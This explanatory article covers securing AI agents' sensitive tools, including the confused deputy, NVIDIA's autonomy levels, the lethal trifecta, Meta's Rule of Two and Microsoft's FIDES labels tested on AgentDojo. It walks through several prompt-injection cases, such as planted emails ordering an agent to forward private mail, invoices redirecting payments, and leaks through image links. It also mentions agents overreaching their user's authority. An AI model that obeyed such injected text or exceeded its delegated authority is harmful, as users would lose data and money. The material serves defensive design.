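# Sensitive actions by AI agents and how to identify the tools that need scrutiny

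## How an AI agent acts with its user's authority

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools to carry out a user's request. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or places an order. The tools work because the user has given the agent some power to act, called delegated authority, through an account, a payment card or an instruction to go ahead. An action is sensitive when it uses delegated authority to affect something, or when it causes a physical change such as unlocking a door. Such an action can go wrong because the agent misjudges what its user wanted, or because a stranger gets the agent to read text that makes it use the user's authority for the stranger's purposes.

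By December 2026, subscribers to an ordinary ChatGPT plan could let OpenAI's agents, called dots, sign in to websites and, in the US, complete purchases with their approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Meta's competing agent, Muse, connects to email, calendars, payments and smart-home functions, according to ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*.

### From a request to a tool call

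Suppose a user types "book the dinner and tell my sister". The application that runs the model combines this request with the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, description and inputs. The model reads the combined text and writes a continuation. To find out which dinner the user means, it writes a short structured message that names the calendar tool and gives a date range.

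Ordinary software, rather than the model, then reads the message, checks that the tool exists and that the agent may use it, attaches the user's credential and runs the call. The software adds the result, perhaps an entry for Friday at seven with a restaurant's name, to the text, and the model continues from there. The model may then call separate tools to read the restaurant's web page, make the reservation, search the user's contacts and send a message.

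The model makes many decisions. It picks the calendar entry, accepts half past eight if seven is full, works out which contact is the sister and writes the message. The software around it decides much less, but it carries out the actions. The request that reaches the booking service contains a valid credential, a time and a number of guests, but not the sentence the user typed.

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes it as one shared contract that replaces a separate integration for every tool. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model, and a server is a program that provides tools. The host opens a separate connection, called a client, to each server. A tool call is a small message. An example from the Agentic AI Foundation includes the method ("tools/call") and the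 name of a weather tool.

The architecture documentation of the Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for consent, user authorization and security policy. Servers should receive only the context they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects privacy, but it also means that a mail server receives a recipient and a message body with no record of where either came from. The address might have come from the user's contacts or from a stranger's web page, and only the host is in a position to check.

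A host can therefore put a check between the model's message and the call itself. Meta's agent, Muse, can suggest an action, and a separate system named Sentinel then allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before dots act. Approval here means a decision that a person makes outside the model before the action runs.

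### What the user lends

Delegated authority comes in several forms, the broadest of which is a logged-in session. When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a small piece of data and treats every later request that carries it as coming from that person. An agent working in that browser can usually do whatever the person could do there, including reading old orders, changing the delivery address and closing the account. With a password manager, the agent can sign in without the user typing anything.

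An OAuth token gives a program narrower access than a password would. OAuth is the dominant standard for letting one program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. The user agrees on a consent screen, and the program receives a token. Each token carries scopes, which are permissions fixed in advance, such as reading a profile or initiating a transfer (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, *PAuth*, 2026). The service checks that the token's scope covers the request. In common deployments it checks little else about the caller, so anyone who holds the token can use it.

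An agent with access to a stored card can spend the user's money. OpenAI's Wallet feature lets agents pay without seeing the card details and requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Hiding the card number prevents one kind of theft, but the user's approval still matters because the agent may be buying the wrong thing. Stripe's warranties and return policy cover purchasing mistakes by Meta's Muse, as Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* reported. A refund can undo a wrong order, but there is no comparable remedy for a message that the wrong person has already read.

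The user's instruction, such as "Book the dinner and tell my sister", is the closest thing to a statement of what the user wants, and usually no outside service enforces it. It is also incomplete, because the user has not said whether the agent may pay a deposit or whether the sister should hear who else is coming. Some instructions remain in effect for weeks. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought has since dropped in price, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

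The law has older terms for this kind of arrangement. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must then stay within its actual authority, which is what it reasonably believes the principal wishes, based on what the principal has conveyed. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, caution that this definition does not necessarily fit everything that commerce calls an "agent", so the legal terms are useful here but do not settle who is liable when software exceeds its authority.

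### Why a scope does not capture the request

Scope in the legal sense depends on what the principal wants, whereas an OAuth scope is only a category of operation. Sharma and colleagues explain the difference by separating the operator, which is the tool (such as "send mail" or "transfer"), from the operands, which are the particular values (such as the recipient and the amount). OAuth scopes attach to operators. If Alice wants her agent to send $100 to Bob, her bank has to ask her for a general transfer permission, which covers any amount to any recipient.

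In the dinner example, too, a "send mail" scope permits a note to the sister with the time and place, but also one with the wrong date, or an email that sends the user's bank statements to a stranger. The mail service would accept all of these as authorized. An agent can send the wrong email even without an attacker, because a model can misjudge and overreach, going beyond what its user authorized.

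This mattered less before agents. Sharma and colleagues note that people mostly used OAuth for social login and data sharing, and seldom for banking or trading. Developers also wrote the automation in advance, so the code determined what a program would do with a permission, whereas an agent works out its steps as it runs.

Sharma and colleagues argue that splitting permissions into finer scopes, such as "send internal email" and "send external email", does not work. The number of permissions multiplies with each input, so an operation with three inputs, each split into two classes, needs eight. Amounts of money would need many narrow bands. Some correct values also do not exist until the task is under way, as when a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance.

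Their alternative, PAuth, treats the user's sentence as the authorization. Each service receives the signed text of the task and uses a language model to derive the call it should expect. If the card balance turns out to be $400, the bank accepts a payment of $100 to the card company. A payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, goes back to the user as a specific question. Each value comes with a signed record of the computation that produced it, which makes the check possible. The researchers tested the design on 100 normal tasks and 634 tasks with an injected unwanted operation. Every normal task ran without extra permissions, and every injected operation raised a warning.

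This result depends on demanding assumptions. The services' language models must translate the task correctly, and the researchers treat ambiguity in the user's wording as a separate problem, so the result doesn't cover an ambiguous request like "Book the dinner." Every service involved also receives the text of the task, so the restaurant would learn about the sister.

### The confused deputy

The danger of giving a program more authority than its task requires is much older than language models. The standard account is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the systems architect Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also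 collected usage statistics in its own file, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to the system directory that contained that file.

The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the output overwrote the billing records. This involved no break-in, only the compiler using its legitimate permission in a way that nobody at Tymshare had intended.

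Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that had installed it. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch explicitly between the two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

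An agent is a deputy of this kind. It holds the user's mail token and payment card, and it takes in names, addresses and requests from many other people. Its position is worse than the compiler's in one respect, because everything it receives arrives in the same text. The name of the compiler's statistics file was part of its code and the name of the output file came from the customer, so a programmer could at least see that the two arrived by different routes.

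### Instructions hidden in data

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. Someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or the user's accounts, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Any content that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered is untrusted data, even if it is harmless.

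A language model cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart because it receives both as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Developers insert markers to show where the user's words end and a tool's result begins, and they train models to give the user's words priority. Trained models have a strong tendency to do so, but the training does not enforce a separation the way a well-built database interface does between a command and the values a customer types into a form.

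Users would not want a perfect barrier either. Someone who asks an agent to "do what my sister suggests in her email" wants the email to steer the agent. Whether a sentence in the email is a helpful suggestion or an abuse depends on what the user meant, and the agent may not be able to tell from the wording alone.

Early prompt injections could be as crude as a direct command inserted into a Wikipedia article, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). As models learned to ignore those, attackers turned to social engineering, with messages that resemble routine office business. One example from 2025, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI, worked half the time in testing. Filters for malicious text usually miss such messages. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

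OpenAI also reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. This excludes attacks it hasn't detected, and the company does not expect refusal to be enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the company is optimistic about reducing the risk but concedes that prompt injection may never go away entirely. OpenAI advises limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a shop caps the refunds a customer service worker can give.

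For this purpose OpenAI borrows source-sink analysis from conventional software security. A source is a point where untrusted data enters the system, and a sink is a sensitive tool that the data might reach. An attacker needs both. In the dinner task, the restaurant's web page is a source, and so is the calendar entry if somebody else sent the invitation. The booking tool and the message tool are sinks. The tool that reads web pages can be both a source and a sink, because the address it requests can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

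A defense at the sink can work even when the text has manipulated the model. OpenAI's version, Safe Url, checks whether information from the conversation would go to a third party, and if so, either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transmission. But Meta's executives told Axios that users who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse asks about the more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorized them. Developers who follow that policy have to decide in advance which tools are sensitive, and NVIDIA's two-part test addresses that question.

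## NVIDIA's two-part test for sensitive tools

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, published in February 2025, describes a two-part test that developers apply to one tool at a time. They first look at what the tool does, and treat it as potentially sensitive if it acts for a user in a way that requires the user's delegated authority or if it causes a physical change. They then work out whether untrusted data could influence the tool.

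NVIDIA's examples of sensitive actions are completing a purchase, sending an email, moving a robot and setting a thermostat. The physical criterion covers actions that don't involve a user's account. For example, a warehouse robot that accepts commands from any program on the local network could still injure someone.

The word "potentially" matters because a sensitive tool does not always need a restriction. For example, strangers cannot misuse an ordering tool through the agent if nothing they write reaches it. However, the test is about attackers, and tracing data would not reveal when an agent misreads its user.

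### Why the tool and the data flow are separate questions

NVIDIA reports that its early work on securing agents led it to conclude that most of the risk comes from their tools. If an agent has no tool for sensitive or physical actions, the main risk from manipulating its model is misinformation, even in a complex workflow. Such an agent can only produce text. An attacker with full control of the model can make the text false, but a person still has to believe it and act on it.

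Red team members Lynch and Harang (2025) turned this into a sequence of steps in *From Prompts to Pwns*, prepared for the Black Hat security conference. They advise developers to first accept the risk of misinformation and reduce it with citations and user education. Developers should then identify the sensitive actions their tools might take, track the flow of data from untrusted sources, and add manual approval where needed.

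An agent without sensitive tools can still cause harm by misinforming people. In one of Lynch and Harang's examples, a planted document leads a workplace assistant to ask an employee for a password, and the employee types it in. Here the employee takes the sensitive action, so withholding sensitive tools from an agent only prevents it from taking such actions itself.

How hard it is to trace untrusted data depends on how the system chooses its steps. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, which accompanies a library for building agents, ranks systems by their level of agency. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the program's flow. Higher up, the model chooses which functions to run, and at the top it can start other agents or write its own tools.

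NVIDIA considers that scale a quick guide to a system's overall risk, but prefers to assess tools and data flow separately. A simple program with a sensitive tool can be fairly low-risk if developers keep untrusted input away from the tool, and so can a fully autonomous agent that has no sensitive tools and whose output is validated before use. Systems that combine sensitive tools with a complex workflow need closer analysis.

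### The four autonomy levels

NVIDIA sorts systems into four levels by how predictable their steps are. Developers have more trouble working out where untrusted data could go in higher-level systems, though a higher level does not in itself mean more risk.

| Level | How the system chooses its steps | What developers can trace | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: inference API | One request leads to one model call | There are no later steps | Standard API security |
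| 1: deterministic system | Several calls run in an order that never changes | The complete data flow, before anything runs | Trace the flow by hand and reorder the steps |
| 2: weakly autonomous system | The model picks a branch at fixed decision points, with no loops | Every possible path, but not which one a run will take | List the flows, isolate or sanitize untrusted data, consider approval at time of use |
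| 3: fully autonomous system | The model decides freely which tools to call, when to change its plan and when to stop | Too many paths to list, because the workflow contains loops | Taint tracing and mandatory sanitization, consider approval at time of use |

Most programs that use a model to route requests are at level 2, which NVIDIA also calls a "bounded agentic workflow". Level 3 includes agents that operate a computer and any assistant that plans its own steps for a request like "book the dinner and tell my sister".

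Reordering means running the sensitive tool before any untrusted data arrives, which is often enough at level 1. Isolation keeps untrusted data away from whatever decides the sensitive tool's inputs. Sanitization removes the dangerous part of the data. This is hard with free text because filters miss well-written attacks, but a program can reduce a weather page to a single temperature and reject everything else.

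Taint tracing works while the agent is running. When untrusted data enters, the software around the model marks the run as tainted and treats every later model output, tool call and result that follows from that data as untrusted too. Lynch and Harang state the principle as "once tainted, always untrusted". For example, a summary of a stranger's email stays untrusted because the email may have controlled the model that summarized it. If the agent then tries to use a sensitive tool, the software either blocks the call or asks a person to authorize it again.

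At levels 1 and 2, if developers can neither keep untrusted data from reaching a sensitive tool nor sanitize it reliably, NVIDIA recommends requiring approval each time the tool is used, as a fallback. At level 3, if developers can neither sanitize the data nor trace taint, the last resort is to require approval for every potentially sensitive tool.

### An assistant with eight tools

A household assistant might have eight tools, including a web search tool that also opens the pages it finds and a bank tool that returns only a balance.

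| Tool | Delegated authority or physical change | Could a stranger have written the result? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search web | Neither | Yes | Source |
| Read inbox | Needs the mail account, changes nothing | Yes | Source, sensitivity open to argument |
| Read bank balance | Needs the bank account, changes nothing | No | Sensitivity open to argument |
| Summarize | Neither | Only if its input is tainted | Passes taint on |
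| Draft email | Neither, if the draft stays on screen | Only if its input is tainted | Passes taint on |
| Send email | Speaks for the user | Not relevant here | Sensitive |
| Place order | Spends the user's money | Not relevant here | Sensitive |
| Set thermostat | Uses the home account and changes the temperature | Not relevant here | Sensitive |

Leaving the two reading tools aside for now, there are two sources and three sensitive tools. Suppose a level 1 program runs all eight every morning in the order of the table, and each step receives everything that the earlier steps produced. Both sources then come before all three sensitive tools, which gives six paths:

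- web page to sent email
- web page to order
- web page to thermostat
- inbox to sent email
- inbox to order
- inbox to thermostat

A stranger's email could therefore affect what the household buys and how warm the house is. If the order comes from a standing grocery list and the thermostat follows a schedule, neither step needs the web or the inbox. The developer can then move the bank balance, the order and the thermostat to the start of the run, which removes four of the six paths.

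The two paths to the sent email remain because the email is supposed to report what the assistant found. The developer can hard-code the recipient so untrusted text can change the message but not where it goes. The developer can also keep the bank balance out of the text given to the drafting step, so the email can't reveal it. The user can then read the message before it is sent.

Sometimes a sensitive step needs outside data. If the thermostat should follow the weather forecast, the program can extract one number from the web page and allow only settings between, say, 17 and 22 degrees. Someone who controls the page could still choose a setting within that range, but could not turn the heating off.

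Reordering also works only if the assistant starts each morning with no memory of earlier sessions. Lynch and Harang list memory that lasts between sessions as both an input to the model and an output from it. If this assistant keeps notes, Monday's email can influence Tuesday's order, even though that order runs before Tuesday's email arrives.

After the summary, a level 2 version might let the model decide whether to send the email, place an order or stop. The developer can still check each of these three branches.

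### The same tools in a free-running agent

A level 3 agent can call any of the eight tools at every step, so five steps allow 8^5 = 32,768 sequences. In 15,690 of them, or 48%, a source comes somewhere before a sensitive tool. Ten steps allow more than a billion sequences, of which about 85% contain such a path. These percentages are not the odds of a risky run, because agents do not choose tools at random. But there are too many paths for developers to inspect one by one, especially since each sequence also allows countless recipients, amounts and messages.

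Taint tracing doesn't require listing sequences of tool calls. In its simplest form, the software keeps one mark for the whole run and needs only a list of which tools are sources of untrusted data and which are sensitive. The drawback is that it must treat every step after the first untrusted input as tainted. NVIDIA considers taint tracing almost intractable in the general case at level 3, because loops can carry untrusted data to any later step. An assistant that starts by opening the inbox would need approval even for an order that the user described exactly. Formal label tracking, which attaches marks to individual values, can be more selective.

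Frequent permission requests encourage the reflexive approval that worried Meta's executives. Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid developers by replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, according to Willison in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative when it ran the study, but the result still counts against manual approval.

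NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, still calls for fresh approval each time an agent tries to go beyond its isolation controls, because an attacker could exploit a stored approval later. This is tolerable only if such requests are rare, so developers have good reason not to classify too many tools as sensitive.

### Hard cases: reading, links and code

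Reading private mail requires delegated authority, so it is a sensitive action if the test is taken literally. But NVIDIA's examples all change or send something, which suggests a narrower meaning. If reading counts, five of the eight tools are sensitive instead of three, and a tainted assistant would need permission to check a bank balance.

But reading can do harm once untrusted data is involved. A web page might lead the agent to search the mailbox for a password reset message. Nothing has leaked at that point, but the secret is now in the text the model uses to write its next tool call. Lynch and Harang advise developers to assume that an attacker can use whatever the model can see, and to process untrusted and sensitive data separately. It makes sense to record whether a tool can access private data, even if the tool needs no approval of its own.

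Links and images are harder to spot because they may not look like tools. To display an image, a chat window requests it from a web address. That request can carry private data out, just as a page request can, even though the agent never called a "send" tool. NVIDIA mentions this kind of leak. Lynch and Harang warn developers that they probably have more tools than they think, and recommend removing links from the model's output and using only links from fixed sources.

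Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a problem of this kind in May 2026. As Willison describes it, the agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain external images, so opening one could pass data to an outside site even though the message itself never left the account.

An agent can reveal information just by choosing which page to read. Anthropic had restricted Claude's page-reading tool to addresses from the user or search results, but the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. According to Willison, Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could learn the user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude chose, and Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

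A tool that runs code can't be classified by its name, because it can do whatever its environment permits. If it can access a mail credential, for example, it can send email. A tool that writes files can have the same effect, because another program may later run the file. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which its red team published in July 2026 after six months of testing agents, ranks arbitrary code execution as the highest-impact risk in an agent that an attacker can reach.

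Checking the tool call is not enough for a tool that runs code, because the application that approved the code can no longer monitor it once it is running, as NVIDIA explained in January. The operating system has to impose the limits by blocking unapproved network connections and preventing writes outside a designated workspace. Developers therefore need to classify the environment the code runs in by the credentials, files and network addresses it makes available.

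### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two other rules from 2025 are based on an agent's combined capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) described three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He advises users to avoid combining all three.

Tools can complete this combination even if none of them looks alarming on its own. Willison points out that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers, and a supplier cannot protect users from a combination that the users assemble themselves. A single server can also provide the whole combination. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues filed by strangers, open private code repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code.

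Willison considers external communication usually the easiest of the three to restrict, because the agent loses the least usefulness. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests for this reason. Injected instructions can still make an answer wrong, so the remaining risk is roughly the one NVIDIA attributes to an agent without sensitive tools.

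The trifecta applies only to stolen data, a limit that Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledged when welcoming a broader rule from Meta. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

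An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to supply another reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a malicious message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can let it read only messages from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no private data. The developer can also let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The properties can change during a session. An agent might browse the internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

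Willison objected to the rule because Meta's diagram originally marked any two properties as "safe", yet untrustworthy input together with the power to change state can do harm even when the agent has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without that property can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

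Ayzenberg's answer is reasonable, but it means that developers must decide which systems are sensitive before they can apply the rule. The two-part test helps with that decision. The three approaches give different results for pairs of tools from the household assistant:

| Tools in use | Two-part test | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox, send email | Untrusted data can reach a sensitive tool | All three capabilities | All three properties |
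| Search web, set thermostat | Untrusted data can reach a sensitive tool | No private data | All three, if the thermostat counts as a sensitive system |
| Search web, read bank balance | No sensitive tool, if reading does not count | All three capabilities | All three properties |
| Read bank balance, place order | Sensitive tool, but no untrusted data | No untrusted content | No untrustworthy input |

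The thermostat shows why a separate criterion for physical changes is useful. The combination rules work better for the web search and the bank balance, because a page request can send the balance to a stranger even though neither tool changes anything. A developer could use the two-part test to find the sensitive tools and the trifecta to check the rest for leaks. None of the three approaches restricts an agent that reads the balance and then spends too much of it. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve.

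Both combination rules assume that models cannot reliably resist prompt injection, and the evidence for this in 2025 was strong. Willison cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Newer models have resisted attacks much better in some tests. Willison reports that in July 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to attack three Claude models running with Anthropic's automated safety checks, and none succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the work, which covered 72 scenarios in coding tools. NVIDIA's red team wrote that same month that frontier models are harder to manipulate, but that attackers with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them. A developer whose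 agent can spend money or unlock a door therefore still has to plan for a persistent attacker.

### What NVIDIA added in 2026

NVIDIA's 2026 guidance for companies gives more weight to whether an action writes, meaning that it changes or sends something. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* typically lets agents read, search, summarize and draft without review if the inputs are trusted and a person reads the output. Human review is mandatory for writes, for untrusted data, and for output that goes to another agent with no person in between. Under these rules, checking a bank balance needs no approval unless the run includes text from a stranger.

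NVIDIA gives several reasons for reviewing writes. Its *Agent Blueprint Patterns* adopts the lethal trifecta and identifies outbound network traffic and writes as two ways for data to escape. Writes are also harder to undo than reads, and review makes a named person accountable for the action. Review can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker, such as updating the wrong ticket or deleting the wrong file, both of which NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* includes among the dangers it addresses.

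NVIDIA also narrows the agent's authority. *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes a signed delegation record for each job, which specifies the task, resources, tools, duration and whether a person must review writes. The software that runs the agent enforces the record at every tool call, and the user or sponsor can revoke it. The record is more specific than a standing permission to send mail but, unlike PAuth, need not fix an exact amount or recipient.

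All of these checks belong outside the model, as Meta's Sentinel does. NVIDIA's red team found that instructions telling a model to avoid dangerous behavior, and second models that judge its actions, routinely failed against manipulation. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, from August 2026, therefore leaves the decision to allow an action to the environment the agent runs in. That environment should check every effect, including network requests, messages and commands to devices. If a control fails, the system should fall back to a safe state that its operators chose in advance. For physical equipment, that may mean continuing to operate under control, because stopping abruptly could be dangerous.

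NVIDIA's rules for email are less clear. They allow an agent to search, read, summarize and draft messages, with review before sending. But an inbox is full of untrusted data, and the general rule that such data must always trigger review would, taken literally, require someone to review every summary of a stranger's message. The email rules suggest that NVIDIA considers review before sending sufficient, with a list of permitted network addresses to block other leaks. However, that list restricts the agent's own workspace and may not cover the program in which the user reads the result, where the Copilot Cowork leak occurred.

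## Tracing untrusted text through an email assistant

An assistant that summarizes email has to read text from strangers and then send a message. Basic taint tracing uses a single mark for the whole run, so it would block almost every such message or refer it to the user. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, labels individual pieces of data instead, so software can check each message against the data that went into it.

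*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the agent to forward a message from the user's mailbox to an outside address. The paper's software, FIDES, records that the email is untrusted and limits what the agent can do after reading it, without trying to recognize the attacker's instruction.

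The technique is called information-flow control and dates from the 1970s. Software labels data as it enters the system, carries the labels over to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

### Labels for trust and for readers

FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with the data. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. For an email, Costa and colleagues list the sender and the recipients.

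When a model writes something new from several inputs, the software can't determine which of them influenced the result. It therefore treats the result as untrusted if any input was untrusted, and allows only people who could read every input to read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article about building FIDES into real products, gives an example that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious but may not see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are:

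{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the agent is not allowed to reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on the first email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply without approval.

The check does not depend on the wording of the reply. A note telling Marco only that the figures aren't ready would carry the same label and need Alex's approval. So would a reply to Priya, who never received Marco's email. The agent could avoid both problems by handling the two emails in separate runs with no shared memory.

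### Two checks before a tool runs

FIDES can apply two checks to a tool call. The trust check allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The reader check allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is already permitted to read it.

In the manager example, both checks would stop the agent from forwarding a private message to the attacker. The decision to forward it came from an untrusted email, and the attacker is not permitted to read it.

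The reader check alone would limit the damage from prompt injection but not prevent it, because a stranger could still make the agent send messages to people who are allowed to read them. The trust check alone lets the agent share private data with new people, on the assumption that the user intended it. Alex could therefore tell the agent to forward Priya's figures to Marco, but the agent could also forward them because it misunderstood Alex's instructions.

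Costa and colleagues used different combinations for different tools in their experiments:

- Sending an email or creating a calendar event had to pass either check.
- Deleting an email, sharing a file, sending money and changing a password had to pass the trust check.
- Adding people to an existing calendar event, which reveals the event to them, had to pass both.

They also extended the reader check to block messages that contain untrusted links, which can leak private data.

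### Keeping the email away from the planner

With these checks alone, an agent that read the project emails could no longer make a trusted decision to send the summary, even if none of the emails were malicious. FIDES solves this by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the next tool call. The summary task then takes three steps:

1. The planner calls the mail tool. The software stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the planner only their names.
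2. The planner asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to summarize the contents of those variables. The software stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner calls the send tool with the manager's address and the name of the summary variable. The software checks the call, inserts the summary and sends the message.

The planner never reads the emails, so its decision to send the summary depends only on the user's request. The attacker's email cannot add a recipient or start a second message. However, the isolated model reads that email, so it can still corrupt the summary, and the manager might receive an empty or false report.

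Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. FIDES hides data more selectively, letting the planner see anything that would not make its current labels more restrictive. The planner can also open a variable when it has to, but everything it does afterward counts as influenced by the variable's contents.

Sometimes the planner needs only a small piece of information. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The isolated model can read the emails and answer yes or no, and the software rejects any other output. The planner sees only that answer, so the emails can influence its choice through only one bit of information. A developer can let a yes-or-no answer trigger a sensitive action while still blocking free text.

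The answer could still be wrong. A stranger could add an unwanted meeting to the calendar and choose its date and participants, but could not turn the task into a bank transfer.

The labels also don't track information that the agent reveals through its choices. If it replies to a stranger only when a private email contains certain news, the stranger learns something just from getting a reply. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

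### Recipient, attachment and body

The summary task shows why a single label for the whole send tool is too coarse. The message body summarizes other people's emails, so it has to contain untrusted text, but the recipient field doesn't. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trusted data for the decision to send and for the recipient, while allowing untrusted data in the message. The same reasoning applies to attachments.

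| Part of the call | What a stranger could do by controlling it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Make the agent send messages the user never requested | The decision must rest on trusted data |
| Recipient | Redirect the message | The address must come from the user or another trusted source |
| Attachment | Choose a private file to send | The choice of file must be trusted, and every recipient must be allowed to read it |
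| Body | Mislead the recipient or add a harmful link | Untrusted text is acceptable if the recipients may read it and it contains no untrusted links |

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for payments. A user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but the user has to specify the recipient.

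Microsoft's prototype for MCP can label each argument separately, using a metadata field the protocol already provides. In one example, a tool posts messages to a chat channel. Before an untrusted decision can lead to a post, the software checks whether all the channel's members are permitted to read the message. If some are not, it identifies them and asks the user for approval. This question is more specific than whether the agent may send a message.

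Costa and colleagues did not test the separate rule for recipients in the FIDES experiments. Their simplified trust check covered the decision to call a tool but ignored the integrity labels on the arguments. Suppose a user asked an agent with this check to reply to the contact named in the latest invoice, and the isolated model took the address from the invoice. The call would pass the check even though a stranger had chosen the recipient.

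### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. During an attack, the benchmark places an instruction in data the agent will read. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

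With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no checks. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its checks turned off and none succeeded with them on.

The basic agent also stopped every attack when it used the same checks. The security therefore comes from the labels and checks, while the variables help the agent complete more tasks under those restrictions. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. The o1 results, as percentages of tasks completed without an attack, were:

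| Agent using o1 | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

The loss was smallest in the office environment, which includes email. Only 5% of the tasks there required the planner to choose its actions based on data it found, compared with more than 40% in banking and Slack. In many banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust check is meant to prevent.

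The researchers counted zero successful attacks, but they had labeled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every attack in the test by design. A developer labeling a real mailbox has no such list of attacks. The researchers also excluded attacks that changed only the agent's text, such as a planted travel recommendation, because FIDES does not try to prevent those.

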